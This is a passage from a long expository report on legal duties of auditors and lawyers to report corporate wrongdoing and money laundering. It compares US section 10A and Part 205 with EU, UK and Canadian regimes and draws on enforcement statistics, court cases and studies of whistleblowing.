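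By November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* again listed noncompliance as a current project. Staff were evaluating feedback and developing a project plan, but the PCAOB gave no date for a proposal. It plans to consider a "scalable, risk-based approach" and closer alignment with section 10A and with international and other American auditing standards. That may mean a narrower duty than the one it proposed in 2023. The 1988 standard remains in force until the PCAOB adopts a new one.

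## Duties to report directly to the authorities in Europe, Britain and Canada

American law requires an auditor to alert the SEC only after a company's board has refused to act, and it never requires a lawyer to do so. European Union law can require an auditor to report to the authorities sooner. In Britain, lawyers and accountants can be imprisoned for failing to report suspected money laundering. Canada tried to include lawyers in a similar scheme, but the lawyers' regulators challenged their inclusion in court and won.

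### Auditors in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) governs audits of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Articles 7 and 12 each impose a reporting duty on the auditors of these entities.

Article 7 works like section 10A, but the auditor's duty starts earlier. An auditor who suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, an irregularity such as fraud in the accounts must inform the company and invite it to investigate and correct the problem. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authority chosen by the member state. The irregularity need not be material. But on a literal reading, a company can avoid a report to the authority by investigating and then doing nothing, and Article 7 sets no standard for the investigation.

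Article 12 closes much of this gap. The auditor must promptly tell the company's supervisor, or the audit regulator if the member state prefers, about any information from the audit that could lead to one of the following:

- A material breach of the laws that govern the company's authorisation or its particular line of business.
- A material threat to the company's survival, or doubt about it.
- A refusal to give an audit opinion, or a qualified or adverse one.

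The auditor does not have to go to the board first or wait for its answer. Suppose Tarnbrook's shares traded in Paris. Once its auditors confirm the side letters on 21 January, they cannot give a standard report on the draft accounts, and Article 12 arguably requires them to report to the authorities at once. They might argue that they do not yet expect to qualify their opinion because the company can still correct its revenue, but that argument fails when the directors refuse on 6 February. Under section 10A, the SEC would not receive the auditors' report until 23 February.

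An auditor who reports in good faith under either article does not breach any contractual or legal duty of confidentiality. Ireland has extended the Article 7 duty to apply in the same way to firms that check a company's sustainability reporting, under a provision inserted in July 2024 that appears in the Law Reform Commission's *Companies Act 2014* (2014).

### The international ethics standard

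The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes a code that many national professional bodies adopt, issued its own standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations in 2016. It shares the acronym NOCLAR with the PCAOB's proposal, but it deals mainly with how accountants respond to violations they come across. An auditor who finds or suspects one that is not clearly inconsequential must:

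- Find out what happened and discuss it with management and, where appropriate, the board.
- Advise them to correct the violation, limit the harm and prevent a repetition, and to tell an authority if the law or the public interest requires it.
- Obey any law that requires a report or forbids warning the client about one.
- Judge whether the client's response is adequate and whether the public interest calls for further action.
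- Keep a record of all this.

An auditor may tell an authority even when no law requires it, but this is only one of the further actions available. The standard lifts the profession's own confidentiality rule for such reports, but it cannot override national law. In deciding what to do, the auditor must consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would think the response appropriate. An auditor who kept quiet about a serious danger might have to defend that decision to a disciplinary body.

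The permission covers harm that largely falls outside section 10A. Tarnbrook's auditors could tell the safety regulator about a dangerous but financially minor violation at its factory, because the ethics standard covers substantial harm to employees and the public as well as to investors.

Auditors who resign must also give a proposed successor the relevant facts about the violation on request, even if the client objects, unless the law forbids it. Under the SEC's draft rule for lawyers, a successor would have learned much less.

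The board's first draft, in 2012, would have required auditors to disclose some suspected illegal acts to an authority. Many commenters opposed this, partly because legal protection for people who report varies so much between countries, and the board changed the draft to permit disclosure rather than require it. In 2003, the SEC had made the same kind of change to its proposed rules for lawyers.

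### Suspected money laundering in Britain

Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires people in the "regulated sector" to report knowledge or suspicion of money laundering to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency (AAT Comment, *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report*, 2026). The sector includes banks, accountants, auditors, tax advisers, estate agents, and lawyers when they help with certain financial or property transactions. Employees normally comply by telling a nominated officer in their own firm, who decides whether to send a report to the agency.

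The British definition of money laundering covers almost any dealing with the proceeds of any crime, even possessing them. The proceeds include tax that a client has illegally avoided paying, so an accountant who suspects that a plumber has hidden £5,000 of earnings from the tax authorities may have to report the plumber.

The threshold for suspicion is very low. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* in 2006 that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not rest on reasonable grounds. People who suspect nothing can also break the law by failing to report if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, unless their employer never trained them to recognise laundering. A British solicitor who suspects laundering cannot justify silence on the ground that a prudent colleague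 might reasonably see nothing wrong, as an American lawyer can under Part 205.

Failing to report as soon as practicable is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, though a reasonable excuse is a defence.

Suppose a solicitor is handling the purchase of a £400,000 house for a café owner who declares an income of £30,000 a year. The money comes from three companies with no obvious connection to him, and he changes his explanation twice. The solicitor tells her firm's nominated officer, who files a report. Because completing the purchase might itself be laundering, the officer asks the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. Consent gives the firm a defence to a laundering charge. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does, the firm must normally wait up to another 31 days while investigators decide whether to freeze the money. The agency took 2.8 days on average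 to decide in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The solicitor must not tell the café owner why the purchase has stalled. Revealing a report or an investigation is the crime of "tipping off" if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The law exempts an adviser who is trying to talk a client out of committing a crime. Otherwise, the British duty reverses the order of American reporting, because the solicitor reports without telling the client so that the client cannot move the money.

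Lawyers need not report information they receive in privileged circumstances, such as when a client gives it to get legal advice or in connection with litigation. If the café owner had come to ask whether he had committed a tax offence, the solicitor would have no duty to report what he told her. The exception does not apply if the client shares the information to further a crime. Since 2006 a similar exception has protected accountants and tax advisers who belong to professional bodies when they give comparable advice, but it does not cover ordinary bookkeeping or audits.

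### Who reports, and what the reports achieve

The National Crime Agency received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The table covers the 848,036 that came through the agency's new online portal. The other 18,580 came through its old system, including five from accountants and five from solicitors. The agency's *Publications* page now lists a 2026 edition, so these counts are not the latest.

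| Who reported | Reports | Of which requests for consent | Share requesting consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 5,957 | 401 | 7% |
| Tax advisers | 101 | 2 | 2% |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59% |
| Licensed conveyancers | 97 | 54 | 56% |
| Barristers and advocates | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Other legal professionals | 1,104 | 50 | 5% |
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5% |
| Everyone using the portal | 848,036 | 57,214 | 7% |

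The accountancy and legal professions together filed about 1 per cent of all reports. Solicitors asked for consent in well over half of their reports, while banks did so in about one in twenty. A solicitor who asks for consent is usually in the middle of a transaction and needs protection from prosecution, so the figures suggest that solicitors report much more readily when they need the agency's consent than when they only have a suspicion. Some of the difference may arise because the duty covers solicitors mainly when they handle transactions.

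The best evidence that the reports are useful also comes from consent requests. These enabled the authorities to deny suspected criminals a record £382.6 million, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). That averages about £6,600 for each of the 57,666 requests, though a few large cases could account for much of the total. The figure does not measure the value of the other 93 per cent of reports, which supply intelligence. AAT Comment's *SARs Reporter Booklet highlights* says that reports that lead to no immediate action often become valuable once investigators link them to other information. This is plausible, but the evidence is a set of successful case studies from the unit that runs the system, which do not show how many reports went unused.

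Accountants are less enthusiastic. When the professional body ICAEW reviewed its firms' experience, many firms complained that they saw no action and got no feedback after a report (*Suspicious Activity Reports 2025* (2025)). The unit cannot comment on individual reports, so firms have little chance to learn which suspicions were worth reporting.

### Three courts and the lawyer's role

Lawyers' organisations in several countries argued that such duties turn lawyers into informants and destroy the trust their work depends on. Two European courts rejected the argument and the Supreme Court of Canada largely accepted it, but the courts were judging different laws.

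Belgian bar associations brought the first case, challenging the Belgian law implementing an EU directive on money laundering. A Belgian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether making lawyers report violated the right to a fair trial. In 2007, in case C-305/05, the Court held that it did not. The directive covered lawyers only when they helped with certain financial and property transactions, which usually have no link to court proceedings. Once a client needed help with litigation, or with avoiding it, the lawyer was exempt from reporting, even for information received earlier. This reasoning is sound on the right to a fair trial, but the Court declined to consider whether the duty violated privacy, because the Belgian court had not asked about it.

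Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, took the privacy question to the European Court of Human Rights. He objected to French professional rules that required lawyers to set up procedures for reporting suspicions or face disciplinary penalties. In *Michaud v France* (2012), the court agreed that the duty to report interfered with the confidentiality of lawyers' exchanges with their clients, which deserves special protection. It still upheld the duty as a proportionate way to fight money laundering, because the duty exempted litigation and, in general, legal advice, and because French lawyers sent their reports to the president of their bar, who passed them to the government only after checking that the law required it.

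In *Canada (Attorney General) v Federation of Law Societies of Canada* (2015), Canada's Supreme Court considered rules that made lawyers who handled clients' money verify identities and keep detailed records, and that let a federal agency search law offices for those records without a warrant. By then, the law no longer required lawyers to report suspicions. The government had imposed that duty in 2001, provincial courts had suspended it, and the government had withdrawn it in 2003.

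The court found that the searches breached the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches because they did too little to protect privileged material. It also struck down the record-keeping duties as they applied to lawyers. Lawyers who broke these duties could go to prison, and the Canadian constitution requires rules that affect liberty to respect the principles of fundamental justice. The majority recognised a new principle, that the state may not impose duties on lawyers that undermine their commitment to their clients' causes. The rules required more records than lawyers needed to serve their clients, and clients would reasonably think their lawyers were collecting them partly for the state. Two judges agreed with the result but preferred to rely on privilege alone.

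The outcomes differed partly because the European laws had better safeguards, such as having a bar president filter lawyers' reports, whereas the Canadian law let officials search law offices. The constitutional tests also differed. The Strasbourg court weighed confidentiality against the fight against crime and allowed some interference. The Canadian majority treated lawyers' commitment to their clients as a principle in its own right. The law societies also had their own rules on checking clients and limiting cash payments, which weakened the government's claim that it needed such intrusive ones. It is hard to say whether Canada's court would have accepted the French system. The exemption for legal advice would have helped, but a lawyer who secretly reports a client seems less committed to the client's cause than one who keeps too many records.

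None of the three courts measured whether clients had become less frank. The Canadian majority relied on what a reasonable client would think, and the European courts relied on how narrow the duties were.

EU rules on cross-border tax arrangements excused some lawyers from reporting an arrangement because of professional secrecy, but required them to notify the other advisers involved that those advisers had to report it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this notification requirement, partly because the notice would reveal that the client had consulted the lawyer. By that reasoning, even a notice that reveals as little as a noisy withdrawal can violate confidentiality.

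### Over-reporting and candour

The British figures support the fear of over-reporting for banks. A bank that fails to report risks prosecution, while an unnecessary report does it little harm. A low threshold also guarantees many false alarms. If a bank reports 100 customers who each have a one in ten chance of being launderers, about 90 of the reports will concern innocent people. Officials at the National Economic Crime Centre, which leads the response to financial crime, evidently see a problem. The *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* calls for "more focused SAR reporting" and for less activity driven by compliance.

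Lawyers face the same criminal penalty but haven't filed large numbers of reports. Paley, in *SAR struck*, finds the overall volume of reports unwieldy but some sectors, including the professionals who may help launderers, "glaringly underrepresented". The pattern is similar in Cyprus, where the financial intelligence unit received 24,092 reports in 2025, 85 per cent of them from cryptocurrency firms, while lawyers filed 33 and accountants 28, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus receives more than 24,000 suspicious financial activity reports in one year* (2026).

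Lawyers file fewer reports than banks partly because banks process vastly more transactions and use software to flag odd ones, but also because some law firms do not check where their clients' money comes from and so are unlikely to become suspicious. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales examined 6,592 client files in the year to April 2026. *AML compliance improving but solicitors still fined £2.6m* (Rose, 2026) reports that 9 per cent of the files contained no check on the source of the money, and that in 18 per cent firms had collected documents about it without scrutinising them. The regulator filed 24 suspicious activity reports of its own, on matters worth more than £102 million. The files it examined may not be representative, and the solicitors concerned may have reported some of the same matters.

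The American bar's prediction that clients would confide less in lawyers who might report them is harder to test. British solicitors have worked under section 330 for more than twenty years and clients still use them for property and business deals, so the duty has not made that work impossible. But clients often have no choice, and they could be hiring solicitors as before while telling them less. Low numbers of reports could equally result from clients confiding less, clients being honest, or solicitors asking few questions. The ban on tipping off makes the prediction harder still to test, because clients seldom learn that their solicitor has reported them and so cannot react. By contrast, a company would have known immediately if its lawyer had made a noisy withdrawal.

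### What money-laundering reports cannot show about securities fraud

If Tarnbrook and its outside lawyer were British, section 330 would probably not require the lawyer to report the side letters. Advising on an annual report does not normally bring a lawyer into the regulated sector. Even if it did, he could probably rely on the exception for privileged circumstances, because he read the contracts to give the company legal advice. The European rulings therefore give only limited support to noisy withdrawal. The courts accepted reporting duties that exempted legal advice, but the SEC wanted a duty that covered legal advice about securities filings.

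Tarnbrook's auditors would be in a different position, because audits are in the regulated sector. They would have to report the inflated revenue only if they suspected that someone had gained from the crime, as the head of sales would have if he had received a bonus based on the false figure. They would then have to report it as soon as practicable, without waiting for the audit committee, and carry on questioning the company about its revenue without revealing their report.

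A suspicion of laundering is also easier to form than a conclusion about a company's accounts. The solicitor in the house purchase needs only to notice that the money makes no sense, and investigators can then trace it. In a securities case, somebody must decide whether the revenue figure was wrong, whether the error was material and whether the directors dealt with it properly. Investigators can use large numbers of vague laundering reports by matching them against bank records and police files, but a securities regulator would have to examine each company's accounts to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

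## How often the duties are used and enforced

Britain's National Crime Agency received more than 866,000 suspicious activity reports in a year. The SEC receives about five section 10A reports a year, and it has apparently never charged a lawyer with breaking Part 205. The American duties may work so well that companies correct violations before anyone has to alert the SEC, or lawyers and auditors may be ignoring the duties without getting caught.

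The SEC knows how many section 10A reports it receives, and it announces the cases it brings for breaches of the duties. Nobody counts the reports that lawyers make to general counsel and boards, or the violations that companies correct because a lawyer or auditor insisted.

### Section 10A reports

The SEC had received six reports by 14 December 1999, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It had received 29 by 15 May 2003, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). In 2025 the SEC put the average at about five a year over 29 years. The SEC let its official approval to collect the reports lapse in 2021 because it receives fewer than ten a year, too few for federal paperwork rules to apply.

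| Period | Reports | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to mid-December 1999 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Mid-December 1999 to mid-May 2003 | 23 | 6.7 |
| The 29 years to 2025 | About 145 | About 5 |

The first average is slightly too low because the duty applied only to financial years beginning in 1996 or later, and auditors finished few of those audits before 1997. The SEC regulates about 11,500 issuers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate* (2025), which summarizes an SEC notice. Five reports a year is therefore about one per 2,300 issuers.

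Auditors have made few reports, but SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one. Of the 29 companies that auditors had reported by May 2003, the SEC had brought cases against eight and was still investigating ten. It closed the other 11 without formal action, sometimes because the company fixed the problem after talking to SEC staff.

It is harder to know how many reports auditors should have made but did not. In a 2002 study, GAO found that 845 companies had restated their accounts because of irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002, nearly thirty times the number that auditors had reported to the SEC by May 2003. But GAO defined irregularities broadly, and a company that restates has usually done what its auditor wanted, so most of these companies probably gave their auditors no reason to report. The SEC identified seven cases up to 1999 in which an auditor may have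 failed to make a required report. According to GAO, the SEC decided there was no sign of a reportable act in four of them and was pursuing the other three. If reports were missing in all three, that would be half as many as the six the SEC received. The true number was probably higher, because the SEC could find missing reports only at companies it was already examining.

### Cases against auditors

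By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report under section 10A, or about one for every four reports it had received. Six of the cases had settled. GAO found that most of the auditors had accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and such a suspension can end an auditor's career with public companies.

In its 2002 Solucorp ruling, a court held that the SEC did not have to prove fraud or recklessness, which made these cases easier to bring. The SEC had accused Solucorp, an environmental clean-up company, of booking revenue from a backdated contract.

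The seventh case on GAO's list, filed in January 2003, was probably the SEC's action against KPMG over its audits of Xerox. The SEC alleged that KPMG had let Xerox manipulate its accounts from 1997 to 2000 to cover a $3 billion gap between its actual and reported results. It accused the firm of breaching section 10A and other rules. KPMG settled in April 2005 for about $22.5 million, of which $10 million was a penalty and the rest audit fees with interest. That month Deloitte agreed to pay $50 million over its audit of Adelphia, a cable company whose founding family had used it to guarantee their own borrowing. Deloitte had rated Adelphia one of its riskiest clients, and the SEC accused it of failing to design procedures that would detect illegal acts, which section 10A also requires. Neither firm admitted the allegations.

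These cases were mainly about bad audits. The SEC did not separate what KPMG and Deloitte paid for failing to report from what they paid for everything else, so the settlements do not show how large the penalty for failing to report was. Later cases have the same problem. In April 2026 the SEC settled with the partner who had led two audits of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026), the agency found that he had not adequately understood FTX or its markets and had broken auditing standards. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. An auditor who understands too little to notice a fraud has nothing to report, and the SEC can prove that an audit was poor more easily than it can prove what the auditor concluded and did not report.

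*2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* quotes figures from the law firm Skadden showing that the SEC charged or settled with between nine and 17 individual auditors a year from 2019 to 2023. Those figures cover every kind of violation. Enforcement has since fallen. The SEC brought 348 actions of all kinds in the 2026 financial year, down from 456 the year before. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists auditor cases about accounting principles, auditing standards and independence, but none about an unreported illegal act. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB then cut its enforcement budget by 15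 per cent for 2026, which Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (2026) ties to the board's new priorities.

The SEC is setting up a team to investigate auditors, even though its staff has shrunk by 18 per cent. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* (2026) reports that the team will look for a "fundamental failure" in an audit, such as having no second partner review it, and will not second-guess auditors' judgements. This may lead to more cases against auditors, but probably not many about section 10A, because whether a board has dealt with an illegal act properly is largely a matter of judgement.

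### Lawyers and Part 205

No public record shows how often lawyers report up. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, a speech she gave as an SEC commissioner, Lee (2022) says she knows of lawyers who have done so and that their reports sometimes led to internal investigations. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and there seems to be no better evidence available.

The SEC had forecast that 3,640 issuers would set up compliance committees under Part 205. PolicyRisk reports that by 2025 the SEC estimated that about 346 had done so or would, which is 3 per cent of issuers and about a tenth of the forecast. Lawyers and companies evidently saw little need for the protection the committees offered, because nobody was enforcing the rule.

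Lee said that the SEC had never brought a case finding a breach of the duty to report up. The law professor Marc Steinberg had reached the same conclusion in 2020, and Halper and colleagues, who disagreed with most of Lee's speech, confirmed it in June 2022. No such case has become public since. The gatekeepers that Legal 500 lists from the SEC's 2026 results are accountants, auditors and staff of investment advisers. The SEC may have opened inquiries and closed them without charges, which it does not normally announce. In April 2005 its general counsel told company lawyers that his office was looking into potential breaches of the section 307 rules (Prezioso (2005), in *Remarks before the Spring Meeting of the Association of General Counsel*), but none of those inquiries seems to have led to a charge.

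The SEC did pursue lawyers for other misconduct. *Attorneys as Gatekeepers*, by Lowenfels, Bromberg and Sullivan, cites an SEC staff count of 76 actions against lawyers in the three and a half years to April 2005, or about 22 a year. Many of these lawyers had taken part in frauds. According to the SEC, the general counsel of Gemstar, which overstated its revenue by at least $248 million, had signed false letters to the company's auditors. He paid $305,511 and accepted a ten-year ban from running public companies and a suspension from practising before the agency.

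Prezioso explained when the SEC would pursue a lawyer who had not committed fraud. In one example, a chief executive wants to sell unregistered debt securities on the internet. If an outside lawyer tells him that the law requires registration and he goes ahead without telling her, she has done nothing wrong. But if he leaves the decision to his general counsel, who gets the same advice and goes ahead without telling anyone, the general counsel has made the company's decision and can be liable for it. In January 2005 the SEC had settled a case of this kind with Google's general counsel, David Drummond. The SEC said he knew of serious doubts about whether Google could issue more than $80 million of stock options without registering them, and had not told the board.

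Lowenfels and colleagues report that an SEC official recommended the Google case to lawyers who were unsure of their gatekeeping duties. In that case, a lawyer kept a legal problem from the board, which is the failure Part 205 addresses, but the SEC brought the charge under the registration rules. If the SEC can punish that failure as part of another violation, it has less need to prove a breach of Part 205.

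### The Isselmann case

The SEC's 2004 settlement with John Isselmann is the closest it has come to a Part 205 case. *SEC Brings First "Up-The-Ladder" Case* (2004) describes it as arguably the first of its kind. Isselmann was general counsel of ESI, an Oregon company that made equipment for electronics manufacturers. Lowenfels and colleagues quote the SEC's allegations at length.

In the summer of 2002 ESI's chief financial officer and its controller secretly cancelled retirement and severance benefits for staff in Asia, which cut expenses by $1 million. At a meeting on 17 September the chief financial officer told the audit committee that lawyers had approved the change. Isselmann had not reviewed the change, but he named the company's Japanese law firm, and a director took this to mean that the firm had approved it. Isselmann asked the Japanese lawyers for advice on 3 October, and they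 replied on 7 October that ESI could not cancel the benefits without its employees' consent.

Isselmann tried to raise the subject that day at a meeting to check the quarterly report, but dropped it when the chief financial officer objected. Afterwards he gave the chief financial officer a copy of the advice. He did not mention the advice when a member of the audit committee asked him about the wording on the benefits. On 15 October ESI reported a quarterly profit of $158,000, which would have been a loss without the $1 million.

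On 31 March 2003 Isselmann learned more about how the change had been made. The chief financial officer, who had since become chief executive, had made it late one night after hearing of an accounting error. Isselmann told ESI's outside lawyers on the night of 31 March and the audit committee the next day. The committee began an investigation, and ESI corrected its accounts in August.

Part 205 took effect on 5 August 2003, ten months after ESI filed the false report, so the SEC could not use it against Isselmann. The SEC instead accused him of causing the company's false filing and of breaking a rule against withholding important facts from auditors. He accepted a court injunction, an order against future violations and a $50,000 penalty.

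Lowenfels and colleagues think this was harsh. They argue that Isselmann did not know the chief financial officer was committing fraud and could not be expected to check every legal opinion an executive claims to have obtained. This is a fair criticism of the SEC's account of the September meeting, but it is less persuasive about October, when Isselmann had written advice that contradicted the accounts and a director was asking him about them. Under Part 205 he would probably have been in breach, because a general counsel must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond, and giving the advice to the man who made the false entry was not enough.

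The same case is also a rare documented example of reporting up that worked. Isselmann, the general counsel, went to the audit committee on 1 April, and the company corrected its accounts within five months. Outsiders know about his report only because the SEC sued him for waiting nearly six months to make it. If he had gone to the committee on 7 October, his report would not have appeared in any statistics.

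### Lee's case for stronger standards

Lee argued that the SEC had not finished the work Congress gave it, because Section 307 called for "rules", in the plural, and the agency had adopted only the duty to report up. She likened an unenforced rule to no rule at all.

She mainly criticised lawyers who reason backwards from the answer executives want. Her chief example was a 2021 Delaware judgment, in which the court found that a law firm had contrived an opinion to let its client buy out investors on favourable terms, and awarded the investors about $700 million. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the award in December 2022, after her speech, because the client had been entitled to rely on advice from a second firm. The reversal weakens her example but fits her next point, that bad advice can protect the people who asked for it.

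An executive whom the SEC accuses of fraud can reply that lawyers approved the disclosure. That defence normally requires the company to give up privilege, so the SEC can see what the lawyers were told. But some courts have let executives argue merely that lawyers were present and raised no objection, without revealing the advice. Lee said she had seen lawyers give reckless advice that shielded executives from charges, and the lawyers escaped too because the SEC had no standard to judge them by. The SEC can suspend lawyers who fall below "generally recognized norms of professional conduct", but it has mostly done this after proving some other violation, and the norms for securities lawyers remain unsettled.

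She suggested standards on subjects including competence, independence from management, investigating warning signs and keeping records of the basis for advice. She also raised the possibility of supervising whole law firms, as regulators already do with audit firms. According to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, she mentioned a more ambitious alternative, in which Congress would create a board like the PCAOB for securities lawyers.

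Halper and colleagues reply that the advice she wants to regulate is mostly about materiality, which depends on the facts of each case. Judges often disagree about materiality, so a regulator could hardly say which lawyers were wrong. They also ask how the SEC would examine advice without breaching privilege, and suggest that executives might avoid seeking advice if the agency could judge it later. These objections are good reasons not to punish lawyers for wrong advice, but they matter less for standards on competence and record-keeping. The SEC could apply those standards without deciding whether the advice was correct, although it would still need the company's permission to read the records.

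Halper and colleagues also doubt that the SEC still has the power to act, because they read section 307's 180-day limit as ending that power on 27 January 2003. This argument seems weak. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v Pierce County* in 1986 that an agency does not lose its power to act merely by missing a statutory deadline. Halper and colleagues also date the final version of Part 205 to 29 January, so their reading might invalidate the existing rules as well. Prezioso assumed in 2005 that the SEC's authority continued and went beyond reporting. The SEC (2012) cites several statutes as its authority for Part 205, including a separate section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that lets it make rules to further the Act and sets no time limit.

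A court would still have to decide how far those general powers reach, and judges have become less willing to defer to agencies on such questions. The SEC has not tested those limits. Lee left in 2022, and when the agency renewed its paperwork approval for Part 205 in 2025, it proposed no changes.

### What happens to those who report

Lawyers who report up risk their jobs, though the law gives them some protection. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a public company to punish employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, including those who tell only their superiors. In *Lawson v FMR* in 2014, the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a public company's contractors, which include law firms and audit firms. An associate can therefore sue her firm if it dismisses her for reporting the client's fraud. But the client can still take its business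 elsewhere, which is often what the firm fears.

Two cases established that in-house lawyers can use these laws even though their evidence is confidential. One was brought by Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, a married couple who were lawyers at International Game Technology, a slot machine maker. They told the general counsel they suspected that a company it had merged with had hidden problems with an important patent, which would have misled shareholders about the merger. International Game Technology fired both in 2004. A trial judge rejected their claim, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2009. The court held that they needed only a reasonable belief that there had been fraud, and that the judge could protect privileged information during the trial without throwing out the case. A jury awarded them about $2.2 million in 2011.

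In 2013 Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory equipment maker Bio-Rad for more than twenty years, told its audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. Outside lawyers investigated and found no evidence of it. Bio-Rad dismissed him that June. Its chief executive later produced a critical performance review dated before the dismissal, but the computer file showed that it had been created afterwards. The trial judge let Wadler use privileged documents, relying partly on Part 205, which allows a lawyer to use a report as evidence in a dispute about the lawyer's own conduct. In 2017 a jury awarded him nearly $11 million, including doubled back pay.

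In 2019 an appeals court reduced Wadler's award to about $8 million. It upheld his claim under California law but set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial court had wrongly instructed the jury on whether the law against foreign bribery counted as an SEC rule. The case lasted six years, and a lawyer in a state with weaker employment law might have recovered much less.

Employees who report wrongdoing only within their company cannot get the doubled back pay because of *Digital Realty Trust v Somers*. Paul Somers, an executive at a property company, reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers better terms than section 806: twice the lost pay, and at least six years to sue instead of 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2018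 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

Somers and the government had warned that such a ruling would particularly hurt lawyers and auditors, who must by law report internally first. The Court answered that Dodd-Frank protects them as soon as they also tell the SEC. A lawyer employed by Tarnbrook would therefore have an odd incentive to make the optional report to the SEC as well as the compulsory one inside the company, because only then would the stronger protection apply.

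In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v UBS Securities* that employees who sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate. They must show only that their report contributed to the employer's decision to fire them or treat them worse.

The SEC's whistleblower awards mostly exclude people who have a duty to report. The Dodd-Frank Act bars an award to anyone who learned of the violation through a required audit and for whom going to the SEC would conflict with section 10A. The SEC's rules also bar awards to lawyers for information from privileged communications or from representing a client, unless Part 205 or state rules permit the disclosure. Tarnbrook's partner could therefore apply for an award if he told the SEC about the side letters as Part 205 or state rules permit, but a junior auditor who found the same letters and bypassed her firm to report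 them to the SEC could not. She might qualify if she reported that her own firm was ignoring the letters, because the exclusion for audit staff concerns violations by the client.

Compliance officers and internal auditors are generally excluded from SEC whistleblower awards, but they can qualify if they tell their company's audit committee or chief lawyer and then wait 120 days. The SEC made the first such award in 2014, paying more than $300,000 to an employee whose company had not acted on an internal report. Congress and the SEC limited these awards because they did not want to pay professionals to bypass their own reporting procedures. But the limits leave auditors with no financial reason to report except the fear of punishment.

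### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of the subject, examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Most of the cases came from a database of shareholder lawsuits. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the frauds, the press and industry regulators about 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent and the SEC about 7 per cent. Companies' own lawyers were not among the main groups.

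In 82 per cent of the cases where the researchers could name the employee who spoke up, the employee claimed to have been dismissed, to have resigned under pressure or to have lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report. Employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in health care, where they can claim a share of what the government recovers from fraud, against 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Auditors who exposed a client were more likely to lose that client and did not seem to win new business as a result.

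The study provides little evidence about whether reporting up works. It covers only frauds that became public, so it omits any that a lawyer or auditor persuaded a company to stop. Most of its cases also date from before Part 205. It does show that auditors revealed relatively few of the large frauds that became public, despite having better access to the accounts than journalists did.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, first published online in 2023, the same three economists estimated how much fraud goes undetected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all of its clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, investors and the press examined the companies with unusual suspicion. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. The economists concluded that only about a third of frauds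 are normally detected, and that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The estimate depends on whether Andersen's clients were typical. The economists found no sign that these clients were worse than other companies before 2002, but if they were, the true detection rate is higher than a third. Even if fraud were much rarer than estimated, five section 10A reports a year would still be few by comparison.

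Later figures on other kinds of fraud are similar. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, collected 1,921 cases for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them and external auditors 3 per cent. Most of these cases involved employees stealing from their employers, often in amounts too small for an audit to detect, so they are weaker evidence about auditors than the study of large companies.

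### Why the numbers are so low

In 2000, representatives of the audit profession told GAO that auditors rarely report because boards nearly always fix the problem. The SEC's staff agreed that this was one reason but thought that auditors were also deciding that reports were not required. The profession disputed the second reason.

The profession could be right. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 11,500 issuers, or 115 companies, commit an illegal act each year that materially affects their accounts, and that auditors notice a third of these acts, or about 38. If the SEC receives five reports, boards must have dealt with the other 33, or 87 per cent. That is believable, since a board that refuses will probably lose its auditor and attract an investigation. But if 5 per cent of issuers commit such acts, auditors notice about 190 and boards must remedy 97 per cent of them, which is harder to believe.

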